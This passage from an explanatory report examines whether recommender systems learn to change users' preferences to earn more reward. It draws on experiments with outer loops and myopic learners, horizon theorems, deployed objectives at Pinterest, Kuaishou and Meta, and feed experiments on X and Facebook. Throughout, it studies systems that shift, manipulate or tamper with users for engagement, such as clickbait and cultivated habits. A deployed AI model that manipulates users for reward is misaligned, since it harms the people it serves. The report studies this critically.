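Failures occurred even at $T = 1$, when the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step the new copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. The outer loop replaces the original with the copy, which leaves two defectors. A step later both earn −1/2, while the cooperators still earn 0, so copying starts to favour cooperation again.

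This works because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit. To separate this effect from a longer time horizon, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the last $T$ steps. This produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1.

Some runs also failed without any outer loop. In three of five, Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the algorithm would learn to defect. But this learner chose at random only one time in ten and otherwise repeated whichever move had the higher estimated reward. Defection therefore mostly followed defection, which earns −1/2, and cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which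 earns 0. The two estimates could end up almost equal, and the learner kept cooperating.

The Q-learning result depends on a special starting point. The researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of defection going badly and set its previous move to "cooperate". It mostly cooperated in 10 of the 30 runs that began this way, and always learned to defect without this kind of start. Where cooperation did develop, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that setting $\gamma$ to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that Q-learning usually behaves non-myopically.

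The outer-loop result matters more for recommenders because a company that tries several models on live users and keeps the best one is running an outer loop.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article they will choose, and the site puts an article in the top position. Users who like the top article's topic become more likely to return. Seeing any topic at the top also raises a user's interest in it relative to other topics. The simulation therefore includes both covariate shift (a change in who uses the site) and concept shift (a change in what they click on).

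The network learned only to predict the present user's choice. In one of the two conditions, an outer loop of population-based training also copied the more accurate networks over the less accurate ones every ten steps. There were 20 learners, each with its own copy of the same starting population of users, and the researchers ran 20 trials with and without the outer loop.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and both the user base and users' interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the user base typically consisted almost entirely of one type.

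The researchers built the simulation so that users would change even without the outer loop, and tested whether the loop added to that change. The loop might have increased the shift only as a side effect of producing better recommenders, so they compared shift at equal accuracy. The loop caused more shift than the baseline above 60% accuracy and less below it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive the outer loop reveals.

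If that is right, a trial with a weak recommender could be falsely reassuring. But the comparison isn't perfect, because accuracy depends partly on the shift. A site with only one type of user left is easier to predict. The results also held only when the starting mix of users was roughly even and the user base changed faster than individual interests. Moving learners between different copies of the users, which had worked well in the unit tests, did not help here.

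### When a longer horizon helps

In the cases so far, myopia failed because the training was less myopic than it seemed. But even truly myopic training can reward harmful influence, as Carroll and colleagues found in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, which introduced Bob. They distinguish three effects of the optimisation horizon.

The horizon limits what influence is possible. If changing someone's mind takes twenty steps, a system trained in ten-step episodes cannot complete the change within an episode, so training cannot reward it for the result.

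The horizon also determines what influence is worthwhile. Converting Bob takes one step, but it increases total reward only when at least three steps count. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this example to a permanent change between two cognitive states in a finite world without randomness. If the change raises the reward available per step in the long run, every optimal policy makes it once the horizon is long enough. Making the change sacrifices a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with each further step and eventually exceeds that amount, however large it is. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and it doesn't cover users who recover or leave.

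These two effects favour short horizons, but the third favours long ones, because a system with a longer horizon can account for later losses that a myopic system ignores. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns more reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations.

Suppose an ordinary story earns 5 points from a trusting user and a clickbait story earns 8, but after one clickbait story the user loses trust and every later story earns 2. A myopic system, which maximizes only the points from the next story, shows clickbait immediately and ends a ten-story visit with 26 points. Showing only ordinary stories would have earned 50. These figures are invented, but the myopic system in Carroll and colleagues' example makes the same choice. It changes the user for the worse because clickbait earns the most immediate reward.

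Planning a fixed number of steps ahead only partly solves this. Over ten stories, the best plan is to show nine ordinary stories and then clickbait, which scores 53 points because the loss of trust comes after the plan ends. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a system that looks more than one step ahead and replans at every step never shows clickbait.

According to the same paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a system to learn how to form addictive habits in users. Shortening the horizon could bring the clickbait back.

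There may be no safe length even for one kind of influence. In another constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user costs 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off. The totals are as follows:

| Steps that count | Do nothing | Influence the user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
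| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better choice only when the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive to influence users, and lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove it. An engineer could not predict either effect without knowing how users respond over time.

The other terms in the objective matter too. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* proves that a planning recommender can make modelled opinions grow without limit if its objective puts too much weight on engagement and too little on avoiding polarisation. In some cases no optimal recommendation exists. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines where this behaviour begins and also finds that the weights determine whether an optimal policy is stable. Real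 opinions can't grow without limit, so these results are best read as warnings about unstable designs.

### Short-sighted about what?

A system can also optimize for a long-term outcome while choosing one item at a time with no explicit planning, which makes it look myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that predicts, for each candidate video, how long the user's whole session will last if it shows that video next. It then picks the video with the longest predicted session.

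But the length of a session also depends on what the recommender shows later. When engineers retrain the system on recorded sessions, its predictions reflect how its own later choices affect watch time. The updated system then uses those predictions to choose what to show, which produces new sessions for the next round of training. This process follows policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating the long-run results of the current policy and switching to the choices with the best estimates.

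Carroll and colleagues argue that if the estimates are accurate enough, repeated retraining converges on the same policy that reinforcement learning would find. In practice, the estimates are noisy, users change for outside reasons, and platforms filter and reorder the results. This may weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much. Still, the system's effective horizon may be as long as that of the longest-term measure it predicts, even if its engineers call it short-sighted.

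### Drift without an incentive

Even if a recommender is myopic and nothing in its training reveals a benefit from changing users, their preferences may still shift simply because users respond to what they see.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied this possibility mathematically. They write $\mu_t(a)$ for a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$, which can be any positive or negative number. Interests are strongly degenerate if they move away from their starting point without limit and never come back:

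$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2 = \infty$$

A user's interests are weakly degenerate if they pass every limit at some time, though they may come back within it afterward. In the simulations, a user with an extreme interest value is almost certain to click or almost certain to refuse.

For an item that keeps reappearing, weak degeneracy requires only that interest above some level always has some chance of rising further, and that interest below that level always has some chance of falling further. Interest that rose or fell with a coin toss would meet this condition, so weak degeneracy alone is no cause for alarm. Strong degeneracy also requires that the size of each change is limited and that interest far from the middle keeps moving outwards on average. Neither theorem's conditions involve the recommender's objective.

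The conclusion depends on how users respond. In a simpler version of the model, repeated exposure pulls interest back towards a resting level, as it might for someone who tires of a song, so interest settles. Jiang and colleagues argue that users' own dynamics determine whether their interests degenerate, and that the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process.

Their simulation compared five recommenders, each choosing five items from a pool of 100 at every step. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item moved it the other way. Interests shifted fastest under a recommender that chose the items with the strongest reinforcement and also maximised long-run clicks. The second-fastest shift occurred under a recommender that had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed the top five items. Interests shifted more slowly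 under two standard algorithms that sometimes try uncertain items, and most slowly under random selection.

The recommender in second place was perfectly accurate and did not plan ahead at all. It still narrowed the user's strongest interests to five items, as did every other recommender except the random one. Planning sped up the shift but wasn't necessary for it.

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues gave a similar result with a different model of users. Reinforcement learning drove preferences towards a single point, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than the myopic system on the researchers' measure of unwanted shift.

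In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) point out that Jiang and colleagues' model treats items as independent, so a user's reaction to one cookery video gives no information about their reaction to the next. This is an important weakness because real recommenders rely on similarities between items. Kalimeris and colleagues therefore modelled a recommender that represents users and items as lists of features and updates the user's features after each response. It is trained only to predict accurately.

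The users in this model like promising items slightly more than the system predicts, and unpromising ones slightly less. If the system predicts a 70% chance that someone will like a cookery video, the true figure might be 72%. The system raises its estimate, but the user's liking has moved up again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this process can settle only if the user has no preferences. For any other user, the preferences the system estimates grow stronger with every expected update. The result follows from the assumption that users' preferences are always slightly stronger than predicted, and it doesn't establish how fast they would change.

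A recommender can also change its user base without any incentive to do so. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe how people whose tastes a system predicts poorly get less relevant suggestions and engage less, so the system has less data to learn their tastes from. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a new user replaced everyone who left, but the active users became less representative over time and stayed that way, even without an initial bias against either of the two user groups.

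Evidence from real platforms is more limited. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) found signs of self-reinforcing interests in clicks on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and weaker signs in purchases. Neither result shows what Taobao's training objective rewarded.

If drift happens even without an incentive, removing the incentive will not stop it, and other remedies may work better. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the drift stopped when new items arrived steadily and the recommender kept trying them. With the two recommenders that never explored, new items only slowed the drift.

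Kalimeris and colleagues also report a large experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, in which reducing exposure to potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%. Facebook (2021) called this a positive effect on users' experience, although engagement is an imperfect measure of that. The result suggests that the earlier level of exposure did not maximise engagement. If users had drifted towards such content, the drift may not have increased engagement.

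## Do deployed recommenders have this incentive?

Whether a deployed recommender can earn more reward by changing its users' preferences depends on what its engineers reward and how far into the future they count rewards. Companies rarely publish a system's complete objective, but their engineers do publish papers about parts of their systems. These papers usually describe the training signal and the results of a test on real users.

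### Pinterest's rewards for what happens next

Pinterest shows people images, called Pins, to save or explore. Opening a Pin leads to related Pins, which lead to more. The company's engineers call this chain a "rabbit hole". Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain how Pinterest rewards recommendations that start such chains in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*.

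Their ideal objective concerns whether people come back:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is 1 if the user is active again within a set time after recommendation $t$, and 0 otherwise. This objective would reward any change in users that made them return more often. But return visits are infrequent and hard to attribute to a single Pin, so the engineers looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether users return.

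The engineers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days a week over the next two weeks. Saving Pins, following long chains and engaging deeply with varied content all predicted this increase. Skimming many topics predicted a lower chance of it, once the engineers adjusted for how much each person had seen. These are only correlations. Someone planning a wedding will save more Pins and also come back more often, whatever Pinterest recommends.

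The engineers turned these findings into three training signals. The first rewards deeper sessions by adding up the saves, downloads and screenshots between a recommendation and the end of the session, with later actions counting for less. The second applies a penalty when someone opens a Pin and abandons it almost at once. The third rewards new interests by doubling the training weight of Pins that a user engages with but that are unlike any of the user's established interests.

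The table gives results of live tests against ranking models without the added signal. A session counts as successful if the user does at least one thing such as saving, searching or opening a Pin.

| Part of Pinterest | Signal added | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Home feed | Deeper sessions | Successful sessions +0.36%, time in app +0.10%, weekly users +0.1% |
| Home feed | Penalty for abandoned Pins | Successful sessions +0.16%, time in app +0.35% |
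| Home feed | New interests | Successful sessions +0.1%, time spent +0.15% |
| Related Pins | Deeper sessions | Successful sessions +0.15% |
| Search | Deeper sessions | Searches leading to a significant action +0.25% |
| Notifications | Deeper sessions | Successful sessions +0.14%, weekly users about +0.11% |

Wang and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning, which they consider hard to deploy, and trained ordinary predictive models on recorded sessions. The resulting system is still not myopic, because a Pin's label depends on how the user responded to whatever Pinterest showed next. It closely matches Carroll and colleagues' example of a recommender that looks short-sighted but optimises for the whole session.

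The labels cover the rest of the session or day, so training can reward a Pin for making someone so interested in bathroom tiles that they save ten more Pins that evening. It doesn't reward a change in taste that reduces saves today but increases them next month.

The system receives the reward for new interests as soon as someone engages with an unfamiliar Pin. This looks more like a reward for changing people, and the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of use rose by 0.18%. But a lifelong gardener who had never looked up gardening on Pinterest would give the system the same reward as someone whom the Pin had converted to gardening.

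*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest project, which uses labels covering a longer period. They record whether people return to a saved Pin on the same day or within seven days. The paper reports an overall gain of 0.1% in active users from a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group.

### From one video to a listening habit

Other companies' optimisation horizons vary widely, and the term "reinforcement learning" doesn't reliably indicate how long they are. The Chinese video app Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning in OneRec, a model that generates recommendations instead of ranking a list of candidates. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model generates 512 videos for a user, and a second model scores each one from predicted behaviour such as clicks, likes and long views. Training then makes high-scoring videos more likely. Each video's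 score gives no credit for what the user watches afterwards, so the horizon is a single video. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has several Kuaishou co-authors, also applies reinforcement learning to the next item only, but it tests the method on public datasets, not on the live app.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a different Kuaishou project, which uses reinforcement learning to raise the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20% of users of the short-video feed, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Under an objective like this, turning a casual viewer into a devoted fan should be worth more than the next view. The incentive to change users can therefore vary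 between systems at the same company, from almost none to fairly clear.

One component of YouTube Shorts is at the short end of this range. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) use watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers to estimate how much a viewer valued one video, after correcting for things like the video's length. They state that "value" here does not mean long-term value to the user. In a 14-day test, their model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The model feeds an early stage of ranking, so its short horizon doesn't tell us the horizon of the whole system.

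Meta has tested a recommender that plans over about ten videos at a time. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a whole list for Instagram Reels or Facebook Video at once, using a model that predicts the user's response to each video given the ones before it. Time spent rose by 1.14% on Instagram Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video. Such a system can place a slightly weaker video third because it makes the fourth more appealing. This influences the user for the sake of later engagement, but over ten short videos it probably works more through boredom and fatigue than by changing lasting tastes.

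Meta has also added predictions about return visits to its ranking. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization* trained a retention model on the most memorable moments of each session and added its predictions to the ranking function for Facebook Reels. Daily users and sessions rose in a long field experiment. *Retentive Relevance* used its survey question about returning for similar posts to promote some videos and demote others. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 percentage points over 14 days, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 points. The paper cautions that these results do not establish longer-run effects on users.

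On Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, *SequenceO1* (2026) uses up to 100,000 items of a user's history to improve predictions of likes, shares, skips and finished videos. Knowing what someone watched three years ago helps predict their next response, but it doesn't make the system optimize for anything after that response.

The clearest example of an objective that depends on changing the user is in audio recommendation. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that combines two predictions. "Clickiness" is the chance that someone will briefly try a recommended item, and "stickiness" is the strength of the listening habit they will go on to have with it. The designers' main hypothesis was that recommendations serve people in the long run by helping them form such habits. They deliberately included in the score the path in the causal diagrams from recommendation to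 changed user to later engagement. Many listeners would welcome the resulting habits, such as listening to a weekly podcast they look forward to.

How far ahead a recommender should look is partly a statistical choice. *Reinforcement Learning User Retention Large Scale Recommendation Systems*, a 2024 talk at QCon San Francisco, describes a production system, serving millions of users, that credits later retention to what people watched or read earlier. The talk recommends trying several horizons. A distant outcome is closer to what the company wants, but it is harder to show that any particular recommendation caused it. This limits what these systems can learn about how recommendations change users, whatever their objectives reward.

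### Choosing models by who comes back

Companies also choose between trained models. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. Most experiments are short, so a typical problem is to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily users six months later.

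Companies can select for long-term effects even when training ignores them. Kuaishou judged the successor to OneRec partly on seven-day retention (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). ByteDance tested the system described in *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) for a month and measured how active people were over 30 days.

Suppose a company tests two models, each trained only to predict how a user will respond to the next video. One of them makes people fonder of serial dramas, which bring them back every evening. That model will do better on seven-day retention, so the company will build the next version on it. Choosing models by retention therefore rewards the change in taste, even though neither model's training did.

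This resembles the outer loop of population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The resemblance is an inference, and no platform has reported that its testing works this way. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because engineers design the candidates deliberately and weigh costs and their own judgement as well as test results, and because two models will usually differ more in accuracy than in their effect on users' tastes. Retention is also hard to improve. *ConAlign* (2026), another Kuaishou paper, reports a 0.069% gain in daily users as a success and notes that most changes to a mature recommender do little for retention or reduce it.

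*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a model tested on a few percent of users still learns mostly from data the old model produced. The test would detect a change in those users' tastes, but it could miss effects that appear only when everyone uses the new model and it trains on their responses.

Selecting recommenders for retention can also protect users. Pinterest's first penalty for abandoned Pins used the same one-second threshold for everybody. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed less regular users becoming less active. Engineers halved the threshold for that group, and the trend turned positive. At Facebook, some users received a feed with fewer of the terms that demote low-quality posts such as clickbait. They were more active than other users by most measures after a month but less active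 after two years, so a company that looked only at the first month would have chosen the feed with fewer demotions. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought such reversals were rare, though they said systematic public evidence was scarce.

### Leading users to new interests

Long-horizon training on large platforms dates back to at least 2018, when Facebook engineers described Horizon, a reinforcement learning system that decided, among other things, whether to send someone a notification. Its reward was based on later activity, with a penalty for each notification sent.

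YouTube's best-known system followed in 2019. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it nominated candidates from a catalogue of around a million videos. A separate model then ranked them alongside candidates from other sources. YouTube judged the system by the time people spent watching. Testing a new policy means showing videos to real people, so the system had to learn largely from records of what earlier recommenders had shown.

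Minmin Chen, a Google researcher who worked on it, told a conference that the system could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending familiar content. Kevin Roose reported the remark in the New York Times in June 2019, along with YouTube's reply that the system was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos.

In Chen's remark, "state" means the system's numerical summary of someone's watch history. That state changes when a person watches a few videos on an unfamiliar topic, whether or not their tastes have changed. The remark is good evidence that the engineers wanted to take people beyond what they already watched, but it doesn't show that the system changed what people liked in order to increase watch time.

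Some academic researchers set out to change what people like, under the name of influential or proactive recommendation. *Influential Recommender System* (2022) starts with an item the platform chose and plans a sequence of recommendations leading to it. Each recommendation has to be close enough to the user's existing interests to keep their trust, while gradually moving them towards the target. For example, if a user accepts a film with some romance, their interest in romance grows and a more romantic film can follow.

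In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) present a method that takes the user's responses into account as it guides them towards a target interest. It reranks an existing recommender's output, scoring each item by how likely the user is to engage with it and how much it would move them towards the target. In their experiments, the method shifted users' interests towards the target with a loss of accuracy they considered reasonable. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) works less directly, by showing the target item to the user's friends and contacts.

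None of this is user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, because the designers choose the target and the system does not learn to pursue it as a way to increase engagement. Many of these researchers want to help people get out of filter bubbles. But advertisers could use the same techniques, and *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) lists effective advertising among their benefits. It also notes that most earlier work doesn't specify how to choose the targets.

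### What companies disclose

Companies publish a good deal about engagement and some information about variety. Srinivas and colleagues found that their lists for Instagram Reels contained 6.23% less content from familiar creators and 1.65% less on topics matching users' known interests. These figures measure what the system showed people, not whether anyone's interests broadened as a result.

Surveys come closer than clicks to measuring preferences. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well videos match their interests and using the answers to improve ranking. This is a sensible check on whether clicks reflect interests, but it cannot detect a change in those interests. Someone whose tastes had shifted towards the kind of video Facebook has most of would truthfully report a good match.

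The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to civic discourse, elections and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks and publish a report. The Act does not require them to measure how a recommender changes users' preferences, so a platform can discuss polarisation without estimating how much of it the recommender caused. The first reports came out in late 2024. Civil society groups that reviewed them complained that they paid too little attention to risks from platform design, including recommenders, and gave too little data for outsiders to check them.

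Public documents therefore support the incentive claim for several deployed systems, over horizons from about ten videos to a week or more. They cannot show that any of these systems has learned to influence users to earn that reward. A gain of 0.1% in weekly users could come from finding what people already like or from changing it. To distinguish the two, researchers would need individual users' sequences of recommendations and Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison policy $\pi'$, which is trained as if recommendations did not change preferences. Only the companies have the logs and models to attempt this. Outsiders usually see one component at a time, without the weights that combine it with everything else in the feed.

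## Do feeds change what real users think and want?

Researchers outside the platforms can't retrain a recommender, but they can test whether a feed influences people by randomly assigning users to different feeds and comparing the groups later. Most of these experiments measure political attitudes, such as views on a war or warmth towards the other party. Some also measure behaviour, such as which accounts people follow. Very few measure tastes, which are closest to what the formal models call preferences.

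### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, which was the default, used an algorithm to reorder posts, hide some and add others from accounts the user did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and paid each to keep to one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. X was not involved in the study, and 4,965 people completed it.

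Before the experiment, 24% of participants (roughly 1,200 people) used the chronological feed and 76% (about 3,800) used the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with people who kept the one they had. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers for attitudes mean more conservative views.

| Survey outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
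|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. On individual questions, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

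Neither experiment changed people's attachment to a party or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to move than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

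Differences in content between the two feeds help explain the direction of the change. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the same person's chronological feed, while liberal posts were only 3% more common. The algorithmic feed also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. The change in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, although Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test this reliably.

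### Follows that outlast the feed

Switching on the algorithm changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues propose that this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed.

Some participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, about 12% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who did not switch. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. The researchers detected no change in whether participants followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

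The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so accounts followed while using the algorithmic feed still appear after the user switches back. At the end of the study, the researchers checked participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who were not using them at the time. Participants who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never left the chronological feed. Ranking can't explain this difference, because the chronological feed doesn't use it. But the result comes from the small group who ran the browser extension, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

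Follows also affect what the recommender shows later. Even an algorithmic feed depends heavily on the accounts a user follows, so someone who follows an activist after seeing a recommended post will probably see more of that activist's posts. The platform can then train on that person's responses to them, which makes this an auto-induced distributional shift.

Someone who followed an activist's account might always have enjoyed such posts but never come across them before, so the follow need not reflect a shift in preferences. The change in opinions suggests that the feed did more than help people find what they already liked, but the experiment doesn't show that the people who followed new accounts were the ones whose opinions changed.

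Another gap in the explanation is that Gauthier and colleagues never turned the algorithm on for someone and then off again. They tested turning it off on people who already had it, many of whom had never changed the default, and turning it on with people who had deliberately opted out. The people who had opted out were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish to be in control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

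Chance is a less likely explanation. The group that could have the algorithm turned off was three times as large as the other, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of only about 0.04 standard deviations, so the study would almost certainly have detected a full reversal of the 0.12 effect.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

The result from X was surprising because larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on attitudes. Academics ran those experiments with Meta, which owns both platforms, around the 2020 US presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds and could not censor the findings.

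*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, in which a random group got a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarisation on issues, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

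*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which left the algorithm on but changed what it favoured for some of 23,377 Facebook users. For the treatment group, the researchers demoted all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, whether or not the posts were political. These sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. Three months of this had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

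People engaged less with like-minded sources overall because they saw fewer posts from them. But they became more likely to engage with each post they did see, so the reduced exposure had not made those posts less appealing.

In a third experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. These users saw much less political news and clicked on less partisan news. Their political attitudes did not change, but they ended up knowing less about the news. Princeton SPIA explains that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

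### How much does the asymmetry explain?

All three Meta experiments took something away from people who had already used the algorithm, often for years. If the algorithm has most of its effect early, by leading people to accounts they keep following, switching to a chronological feed for three months would come too late to undo it. This would reconcile the chronological-feed result with the one from X. It also fits experiments in which people stopped using Facebook, and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed. As Gauthier and colleagues note, one such experiment in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, in 2020, appeared to reduce support for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

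The explanation works less well for the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which pushed down posts from friends, Pages and groups that users were already connected to. If those connections kept people's attitudes in place, cutting exposure to them by a third should have had some effect. A third may have been too little, or opinions may last for months without support from the feed, but either way the follow list is not enough to explain the result.

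Differences in what the researchers measured probably matter too. The Meta experiments concentrated on polarisation, the distance between two sides. On X, affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party, did not change even when the algorithm was turned on. If a feed makes Republicans and independents a little more conservative about Ukraine, a survey of how much they dislike Democrats may not detect the change. A researcher who had asked X users only about party loyalty and dislike of the other party would have reported no effect in either direction.

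The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. On Facebook, political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw in mid-2020. In the X experiment, about half of the posts in the algorithmic feed were political. The two teams classified posts differently, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold gap. A change in ranking is less likely to affect political opinions when the feed contains little political content.

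Critics have also questioned whether the 2020 comparison represents Facebook's normal algorithm. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its news feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed, which was the control condition in the study by Guess and colleagues. The finding that a chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content may therefore depend partly on the study's timing. This criticism is about what people saw, so it doesn't imply their attitudes would have changed in an ordinary month.

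The two sets of results differ less than they seem to, because Nyhan and colleagues' experiment could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the one on X. The asymmetry is a plausible reason why turning off an algorithm reveals little about what it has already done, but researchers would need to turn an algorithm on for new users of another platform to test whether this explanation holds beyond X.

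### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

YouTube has attracted the strongest claims about influence, including the "rabbit hole" theory that it leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using four experiments and 8,883 participants. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

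In three of the experiments, each person started with one video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For some people, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while for the rest, three did. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. The researchers measured behaviour on the site and surveyed people's attitudes about a week before the session and again straight after it.

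Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. When recommendations were slanted rather than balanced, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. But this is weak evidence of a change in taste, because the slanted list contained more videos from one side, and choosing from it at random would have raised that side's share by about 12 points.

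Slanted recommendations barely changed attitudes, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. The starting video did measurably change moderates' attitudes, so the survey questions could detect persuasion.

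The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole hypothesis directly by assigning people to a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not get more extreme from one video to the next.

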